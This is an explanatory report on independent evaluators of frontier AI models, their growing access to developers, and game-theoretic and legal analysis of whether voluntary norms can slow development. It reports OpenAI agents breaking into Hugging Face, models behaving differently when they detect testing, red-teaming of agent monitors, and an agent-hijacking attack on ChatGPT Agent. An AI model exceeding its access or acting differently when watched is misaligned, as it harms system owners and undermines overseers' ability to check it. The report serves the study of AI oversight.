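# Independent evaluators of frontier AI models, and whether voluntary norms can slow development

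## Who the evaluators are and what they are asked to do

Independent evaluators of frontier AI are organisations that test frontier models, or examine the companies that build them, without belonging to those companies. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train them, known as developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The cutoff for counting as a frontier model is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

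Developers also test their own models. Brundage and colleagues doubt that this can reassure anyone else, because much of the relevant detail is confidential, often for good reason, and companies in other industries have a patchy record of checking themselves. Several of the proposal's 48 authors work for evaluators and so have a stake in its conclusion. Their point about confidentiality still holds, because someone who reads only what a company publishes cannot tell whether it left out a bad result.

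These groups attracted little notice for most of their history; CNBC (2026) placed them in a sleepy corner of the industry as late as August 2026. By then OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of advanced models and promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly endorsed the idea. Deliberately slowing the improvement or release of frontier models is now called pacing. Neither man was legally required to act, and their companies compete with each other. The evaluators' new prominence raises the question of whether checks that developers accept voluntarily can slow any of them down while rivals keep going.

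### Four kinds of work

Most of the work so far is testing models. The evaluator gives a model a series of questions or tasks and analyses the responses. Some tests measure capability, for instance at hacking or biology, and others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody assigned, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains.

In June 2026, for example, OpenAI gave the nonprofit METR two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol to test. One was the model's final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a version saved at some point in training). METR (2026) calls the other "railfree", which presumably means it lacked the usual safeguards. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. It had all this access remotely, through a software interface. Developers usually report the results of such tests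 in a system card, the document they publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. NPR found that system cards can give little detail about how the results were produced.

A concern about the whole method is that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change the model's behaviour. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching.

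Evaluators also test safeguards. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with an employee of Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

An evaluator reviewing a risk report starts from the developer's own written argument about how dangerous its models and practices are. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, including sections on sabotage by Claude models and on the automation of AI research. Such a review can cover matters that tests of a finished model can't, such as how a company uses its models internally, but the developer chooses the questions and assembles the evidence. In early 2026, METR tried writing the assessment itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*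 (2026) covers the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all participated.

Incident investigators try to work out how something went wrong. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Investigators can examine behaviour that actually occurred, whereas a test can only try to provoke it. However, an investigation provides little evidence of how often that behaviour would recur.

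An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard, using non-public information. People use the word loosely, and most evaluators do less than it implies. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They judge that the best current practice reaches only the lowest level and that the upper two are not yet feasible. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments more narrowly, as evaluations of models that confirm, or add evidence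 to, claims about capabilities and safeguards.

In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the developer, with access to its systems, staff and documents, whether their job is to test models, review reports, investigate or audit. Much depends on whether they get employee-like access, meaning access comparable to that of the developer's own staff who do similar risk work. In a September 2026 post quoted by CNBC, Anthropic conceded that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

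### The organisations

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes legislation on independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is among the most prominent evaluators. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started it in 2022 as ARC Evals, a part of the Alignment Research Center. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and it has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its funding comes from donations by foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute, which is itself an evaluator. METR takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free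 access to the companies' models.

METR's income has jumped since 2024, when it received $13.6 million in contributions, according to the tax filing that CNBC cites. In October of that year, the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, committed about $38 million to a joint programme by METR and the think tank RAND to test models before release (RAND, 2024). METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) suggested that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, METR had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, more than five times its 2024 contributions. Donors may pay out commitments over several years, so the amount METR can spend in any one year has probably grown less than that ratio suggests.

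Developers operate on another scale altogether. The leading ones have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people, CNBC notes. If $20 billion is the least that "tens of billions" can mean, one such company has raised some 280 times what METR's donors pledged in those six months. The comparison is crude, since it sets years of fundraising against half a year of pledges, and an evaluator does not need to match the budget of the company it examines. It does need enough people to read what the company produces. The investigators at OpenAI faced so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they themselves rated well below that of human researchers, Mother Jones reports. Money may no longer be the tightest constraint, either. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business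 Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

Other research groups study narrower questions. Apollo Research studies whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would catch them. Transluce, a nonprofit, will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI runs on its own models for alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes both assignments. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Redwood Research focuses on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems.

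Commercial evaluators are a mixed group:

- Vals AI builds benchmarks of how well models perform industry-specific tasks. It grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August.
- Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, has staff inside Anthropic to test safeguards and model behaviour. Anthropic pays for the work directly.
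- Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and will use its tools to monitor training runs at OpenAI.
- Irregular, a security firm formerly named Pattern Labs, appears under its old name beside METR, Apollo and the government institutes in OpenAI's list of outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warned in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that small assessors easily come to depend on the companies whose products they evaluate. Vals AI's funding round and METR's donations are two ways to reduce that dependence, though Vals AI's investors also expect it to find paying customers.

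Governments run evaluators too. The United Kingdom set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. It renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The United States also founded an institute in November 2023 and allocated it $10 million in March 2024. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and was renamed again in October 2026, to a name that includes "Super Intelligence".

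Both institutes tested models by agreement with the developers. As late as April 2024, many companies had not shared their most advanced models with the institutes before release. In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. OpenAI also has a voluntary agreement with the British institute.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's experts first thought that no attacker could exploit the flaws. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the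 flaws within one business day.

UK AISI had meanwhile been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the monitoring systems' internal reasoning. The two teams met roughly every week. UK AISI filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and the testing began again. This account comes from OpenAI, which chose the examples, but it describes specific repairs.

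### From the GPT-4 pilot to embedded assessments

The first tests were far more limited. In early 2023 ARC Evals tested versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's new model, for dangerous capabilities such as seeking power. According to OpenAI's system card, ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune the model and test the released version before anyone could reach a reliable judgement.

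METR, formerly ARC Evals, wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had provided no meaningful oversight of either. It was correcting some observers who saw it as a kind of official overseer that would raise the alarm if a developer did something dangerous. The work fell under non-disclosure agreements, METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform a decision about release. In later cases too, an evaluator's name in a system card does not show that the evaluator could have stopped anything.

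| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | ARC Evals reports on its tests of GPT-4 and Claude |
| November 2023 | Britain and the United States found government institutes |
| December 2023 | ARC Evals becomes METR, a separate nonprofit |
| May 2024 | Developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul |
| August 2024 | The US institute signs testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
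| October 2025 | METR publishes a review of Anthropic's pilot risk report on sabotage |
| February–March 2026 | METR assesses risks from agents inside four developers |
| August 2026 | Outside researchers report on the Hugging Face break-in |
| September 2026 | Anthropic announces embedded evaluators from Accenture; six companies sign a White House accord |
| October 2026 | Anthropic gives METR researchers employee-like access |
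| November 2026 | OpenAI announces four embedded assessors |

Evaluators' access has widened a great deal since 2023. Six METR researchers now have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of the company's own risk staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report. Anthropic keeps only a narrow redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from an evaluator's public report. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, conducts narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

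OpenAI then published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. METR assesses alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised.

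### Frameworks, norms and the chain from access to restraint

An evaluator's finding matters more if the developer has said in advance how it would respond. Developers do this in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities require which safeguards. For example, a framework sets out the protections a developer should have in place if a test shows that its model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. METR helped develop the idea in 2023, under the name of responsible scaling policies. By February 2025, it could list frameworks from eight companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

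The developer writes its framework, though, and can rewrite it. Evaluators also rely mostly on voluntary norms, which are expectations that developers accept without a legal duty and that are backed at most by reputation, peers or customers. Examples include the Seoul commitments of 2024, which include pledges to support outside testing, and the one-page White House accord of September 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Employees can also add some pressure. Amodei called for a slower pace after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about the technology.

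For outside evaluation to slow a developer down through norms like these, five things have to happen:

1. The evaluator gets access to the models, people and records that matter.
2. It finds something.
3. It can tell others, whether the public, a government or at least the developer's board.
4. The developer changes course, by delaying a release, adding a costly safeguard or stopping a training run.
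5. Rivals do not simply overtake the developer that held back.

The whole sequence fails if any step fails. If each step succeeded four times out of five, independently of the others, the sequence would succeed about one time in three. The GPT-4 pilot gave METR too little access and no right to tell outsiders anything. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent went well through the repair, but a repair that takes one business day is little burden to a developer and gives its rivals no chance to get ahead. It is therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI would do about a finding that called for three months' delay.

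The steps are also not really independent. A developer that expects its rivals to overtake it has less reason to change course, and less reason to let in an evaluator who might find grounds for doing so.

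## Theory: when competitors would keep a voluntary norm

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show how rivals affect a developer's willingness to hold back. It can also show what would have to change for restraint to be worth keeping up, and which of those changes an evaluator could bring about. It can't predict what a real developer will do, because nobody has measured what developers gain from a lead or how much they fear a disaster.

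### One round of the race

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide once whether to pace or race, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are illustrative. Higher is better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both paced. A promise to pace doesn't change this, since each would still gain by breaking it.

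This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI companies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets the same result for rival economies by assuming that each cares about its capability relative to the other's. Under that assumption, a country that pauses alone loses ground immediately, while the danger it avoids lies in the future.

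The payoff to a lone racer could fall from 4 to 2, for example if customers distrust a company that ignores a safety norm everyone else keeps.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still prefers to race if B races, but if B paces, A now does better by pacing too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or Stag Hunt. In this game, restraint can be sustained if each side trusts the other to pace. If A thinks B will pace with probability q, pacing gives A 3q on average and racing gives 2q + (1 − q), so A should pace whenever q is at least one half.

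Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the general form of this calculation. Five things make a developer more willing to cooperate:

- more confidence that the others will cooperate;
- a larger gain when everyone cooperates;
- a smaller loss from being the only one who does;
- a smaller gain from exploiting the others' restraint;
- a worse outcome when nobody cooperates.

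Cutting the 4 to a 2 works through the fourth. They define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable investment in safety, which is a smaller sacrifice for a company than holding back its best model. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on such games, similarly matches the adoption of safe practices to the Stag Hunt and capability races to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If that is right, trust might sustain a norm of publishing risk reports but not one of delaying releases.

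Executives' support for a general pause doesn't show which game they are in. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But developers in both tables prefer joint pacing to joint racing, so they could support a general pause in either game. The games differ in what a developer would do once it was sure the others had stopped.

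*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) derives the payoffs from profits and the risk of disaster. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

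The outcome depends on the hazard, meaning how likely that disaster is per unit of time, averaged over the race. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone, and perpetual racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria. In one example the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9, so the firms could settle on either. A firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races at once. This difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to make the firm race.

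Fear of a shared disaster can therefore partly replace a penalty. It does so in this model because the disaster destroys the firms' own profits. Firms would have much less reason to slow down if the harm fell mainly on other people.

### What an evaluator can add

Now consider the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with an evaluator who catches a racer with probability p, after which the racer loses L. Racing alone then yields 4 − pL on average, so pacing is the best reply to pacing when 3 ≥ 4 − pL, or pL ≥ 1. L must be at least 2 if the evaluator catches half of all cheating, and at least 10 if it catches a tenth. False alarms raise the required loss. If the evaluator also accuses an innocent developer with probability f, the condition becomes (p − f)L ≥ 1.

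Evaluators can raise p, the chance of detecting a violation, with more staff or with better access and tests. Evaluators such as METR cannot fine anyone, so L, the violator's loss if caught, has to come from customers who leave, a board that dismisses executives, a government, or rivals who go back to racing.

A fine on anyone who races lowers the payoff even when both race, from 1 to 1 − pL. Once pL exceeds 1, each developer does better to pace whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other. If the only penalty is that the rival resumes racing, a developer whose rival is already racing has nothing to lose by racing too, so mutual racing stays stable. A norm that rests on retaliation can therefore hold once it exists, but something else has to start it.

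Retaliation alone cuts a racer's payoff from 4 to 1, so L is 3 and a one-in-three chance of detection is enough. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches nearly the same figure for a pact between two countries that could each secretly resume development. In his example, a country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from resuming development without a response from the other, and 1 from an open race, so a 32 per cent chance of timely detection deters cheating.

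The 32 per cent threshold is encouragingly low, but it applies to a government that calculates its odds. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Monitoring also reduces both sides' payoffs in the model, and neither will accept a reduction larger than its gain from cooperating. Doubling that reduction rules out the agreement. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so 32 per cent is not a target for a real evaluator.

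### How quickly cheating has to come to light

Developers meet repeatedly, which makes retaliation more effective. Suppose two developers play the Prisoner's Dilemma every period, and a payoff next period is worth d times the same payoff now, with d between 0 and 1. Each developer paces until it learns that the other has raced, and then races forever. Cheating goes undetected for k periods.

A developer that always paces collects 3 per period, worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A cheater collects 4 for k periods and 1 in every period after that:

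4(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) + dᵏ/(1 − d)

Multiplying both totals by (1 − d) gives the condition for pacing, 3 ≥ 4 − 3dᵏ, or

dᵏ ≥ 1/3

With d = 0.9, the agreement holds if detection takes up to ten periods, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35, just above one third. With d = 0.7, it holds only if detection takes three periods or fewer. If d is below one third, it fails even if detection takes a single period.

Impatience isn't the only thing that lowers d. A developer that expects the next six months to decide the contest will care little about retaliation a year from now. Askell and colleagues observe that repeated games are generally easier to solve than single ones, but that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single game. Inspection therefore needs to speed up as progress does.

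The delay k runs from the first breach until the rival reacts, so it includes the time an evaluator needs to analyse the results, write the report, clear the text with the developer and publish. If a period is one month and d = 0.7, quarterly inspections followed by a month of writing can leave a breach unanswered for four months, which is too long to sustain the norm. Monthly inspections with the same writing time would be fast enough. With d = 0.9, twice-yearly inspections followed by two months of writing are still fast enough, but annual inspections with the same writing time are not. A developer that knows the timetable can start cheating the day after the evaluators leave, which is an argument for unannounced checks or for evaluators stationed there permanently.

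METR's report on risks inside four developers in February and March 2026 came out on 19 May. If the report had been used to check compliance with a norm on the pace of development, a breach in early February would have gone unreported for more than three months.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a capability race in which delay matters in much the same way. When rivals see a model only after its deployment, a firm can build up a lead in secret. At moderate risk, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag between development and discovery stays below some maximum, and Fudenberg and Koh name METR's embedded evaluators as a way to shorten that lag. At low risk, no amount of transparency makes pacing hold, while at high risk it can hold at any lag. Evaluators would therefore make the difference only at moderate risk, and nobody knows whether the real industry is in that range.

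A small increase in transparency can also discourage competitors from stopping together. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop, and each firm prefers to stop second. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. If the firms trust each other moderately, better monitoring can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, until detection becomes fast enough to restore it. This problem is probably smaller for a pause that a developer can reverse, because stopping first is then less risky.

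The tolerable delay may shrink even while everybody complies. Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner. In his example, a follower that starts when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch the halted leader, but one that starts two years in needs only 5.7 months, and voluntary cooperation can no longer be sustained after about month 19. A reporting interval that was adequate at the start would therefore have to get shorter.

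### Whether findings spur rivals on

Knowing more about rivals has mostly helped so far, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that it can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, several teams race once to build a transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precaution between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's level of precaution, and otherwise causes a disaster. All teams have the same level of enmity, e. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

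When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's precaution equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a precaution of 0.3 and so accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, because more care would leave an opening for the runner-up. Teams that don't know the standings can't tell whether they are in a close race, and they have less reason to cut corners. For two teams the formulas give these chances of disaster:

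| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.4 | 60% | 82% | 73% |

Risk is lowest in both rows when no team knows any results, not even its own. In the second row, where enmity is lower and capability matters little, publishing everything can be safer than leaving each team with only its own results.

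The worry is that an evaluator's report showing one company's unreleased model just ahead of another's would make both companies hurry. The best reply is that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no agreement to keep and no later round in which to respond to one another. They also receive information about capability, while a pacing norm needs information about conduct, so an evaluator could publish whether a developer kept its promise and leave out the scores. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

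In practice, information about whether a developer is keeping a norm overlaps with information about what its models can do. If a developer has promised to stop when its model can do some dangerous thing, rivals who learn that it has stopped also learn that the thing is possible. A promise about the speed of development is also hard to check without measuring capability. Letting evaluators see the measurements and publish only a verdict would be safer, but readers would have to take more on trust. The overlap matters less for models already on the market, since developers advertise those models' results themselves.

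### Whether silence gives a developer away

One hope for voluntary evaluation is that developers will publish their results without being required to, because everyone will treat silence as bad news. Economists call this argument unravelling. Suppose an evaluator has scored three developers 9, 6 and 3 for safety. Buyers know the three scores but not which developer got which, and they value each product by the score they expect it to have. If all three developers stay silent, buyers expect the average, 6, from each, so the developer with 9 gains by publishing. The average for the other two is then 4.5, so the developer with 6 gains by publishing too, and buyers can work out that the third scored 3.

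The argument fails if publishing harms the developer by revealing secrets or inviting lawsuits. Suppose that harm is equivalent to losing 2 points. The developer with 9 still publishes, but the one with 6 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 4, less than the 4.5 it gets by staying silent. Outsiders can then no longer tell whether a silent developer had a middling result or a bad one.

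It also fails if buyers don't know whether a test took place, since a silent developer may have nothing to report. Confidential testing of the kind METR did on GPT-4 leaves outsiders unable to tell, unless the developer chooses to mention it. Evaluators could fix this fairly easily by announcing each evaluation when it begins, with a date for the results, and by saying afterwards whether the developer removed anything. Developers would have to agree to these terms before the results were in.

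The harder problem is whether buyers understand and care about the results. Askell and colleagues compare buyers of AI to airline passengers, who can't judge the safety of aviation software for themselves. They also expect many harms to fall on people who never bought the product and so can't stop buying it. Some findings may even attract customers, because a model that is dangerously good at hacking is probably also good at programming. A government department or a large company that has its own technical staff is more likely than the general public to hold a developer's silence against it.

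### The developer outside the agreement

A pact between two companies does not restrain a third. In an essay quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. The outsider people usually have in mind is Chinese, and Fortune (2026) notes the long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage. In the assurance game, each developer prefers pacing to racing by one point, 3 against 2. An outsider who takes more than one point from those who pace, and nothing from those who race, turns the game back into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

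Gan gives the best reply to this objection. A follower learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. In his model, the follower starts six months behind, and 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from such learning. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. A leading group of developers could use some of that time for safety work and still be ahead when it resumed.

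The reply has limits. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, also six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months. All these figures come from a scenario, and nobody has measured how much a real follower learns from the leader. Timing also matters, because in the same scenario two domestic rules that lower the leader's risk of catastrophe raise the world's risk. They delay the leader late in the race, when a follower that catches up would have a highly capable model. A norm among the leading developers looks most defensible as a limited slowdown that lets members speed up again if their lead falls below a stated level. Members would need good estimates of the outsider's progress to know when that had happened, and evaluators inside the member companies are badly placed to provide them.

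### Antitrust law and agreements between rivals

In the United States, developers who agreed to slow down together might be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing benefits to competition against harms. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, and a standard example is an agreement between competitors to limit output. A joint pause on developing and releasing models has the form of such an agreement.

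The legal risk depends on the design. A developer that decides on its own to pause runs little risk, since Section 1 requires an agreement, while a formal pact carries the most. A scheme in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, falls in between. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. To prove that a pact exists, a plaintiff would use the same commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating that sustain it.

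Safety is not a reliable defence either. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

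Sharing information can itself create antitrust risk. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the Justice Department maintains that exchanging information can violate Section 1 even if the data are aggregated and there is no agreement on prices. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has reason to be careful about what information it passes between them. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that a joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 covered only publicly released models, and repeats the suggestion that antitrust doubts may keep companies from jointly evaluating unreleased ones.

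The usual legal remedies are poorly suited to monitoring. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) proposes wider protection for sharing data that companies have aggregated, anonymised or held back for long enough. Aggregated or anonymised data would hide which developer had cheated, and holding data back adds directly to k.

A norm based on retaliation doesn't strictly need an agreement. Each developer can adopt its own policy, let evaluators in, publish what they find and respond to what its rivals publish. American courts have not treated companies as conspirators merely for watching and matching each other's prices, and watching each other's pace looks similar. A public offer to slow down if others do, such as Amodei's, is less clearly safe, because a plaintiff could call it an invitation to agree. Separate policies also leave more room for misunderstanding,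 because developers haven't agreed on what counts as racing.

Clearer antitrust rules would help. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) requested explicit protection for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity, and the Mercatus Center argued that courts should ordinarily judge coordination on safety testing by the rule of reason. Shared testing is an easier case than an agreed limit on development, though, and guidance on testing may not cover such a limit. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution for a pause would be a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. In June 2026 he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

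## Experiments and records from other industries

The payoff models assume that an inspector who catches a violation will report it, but an inspector chosen by the inspected company may not. Economists have tested this assumption at factories in India, and several other industries have long records of inspecting themselves or letting outsiders inspect them. Those records also provide evidence on whether accurate reporting improves a company's behavior.

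### A randomised trial of auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting factories. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict, since no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

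In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. The visits, samples and laboratory tests at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

In 2009 the researchers and the regulator began a two-year trial on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new system changed four things:

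- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so the plant could neither bargain over the fee nor withhold it.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

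The researchers also back-checked some plants that were still under the old system. For particulates, an air pollutant, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent were over it when back-checked. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the back-checks. The auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of their readings falsely reported compliance.

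The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't explain the change. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39 per cent of the particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks.

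About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution from plants under the new system was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

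The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The rise was small because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, and most of them stayed over the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator responded to violations. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50 per cent over the limit, fewer than a tenth of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For plants at more than ten times the limit, the share was over 70 per cent. Plants reduced their pollution mostly when they expected serious punishment.

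The trial's most important detail for AI may be that accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where plants faced a penalty. Every plant in the trial had the same regulator, so it can't show what accurate reports would have done without one, but the pattern gives little reason to expect that they would have changed behaviour much.

The trial also cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new system got all four. Reported pollution in that group rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. The pay may have caused the rise, but this comparison is not randomised, and the researchers expected the changes to depend on each other. An auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win clients if auditors were back-checked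 but not randomly assigned. A developer that paid evaluators through a common fund but kept choosing them could not cite Gujarat as evidence that its arrangement works.

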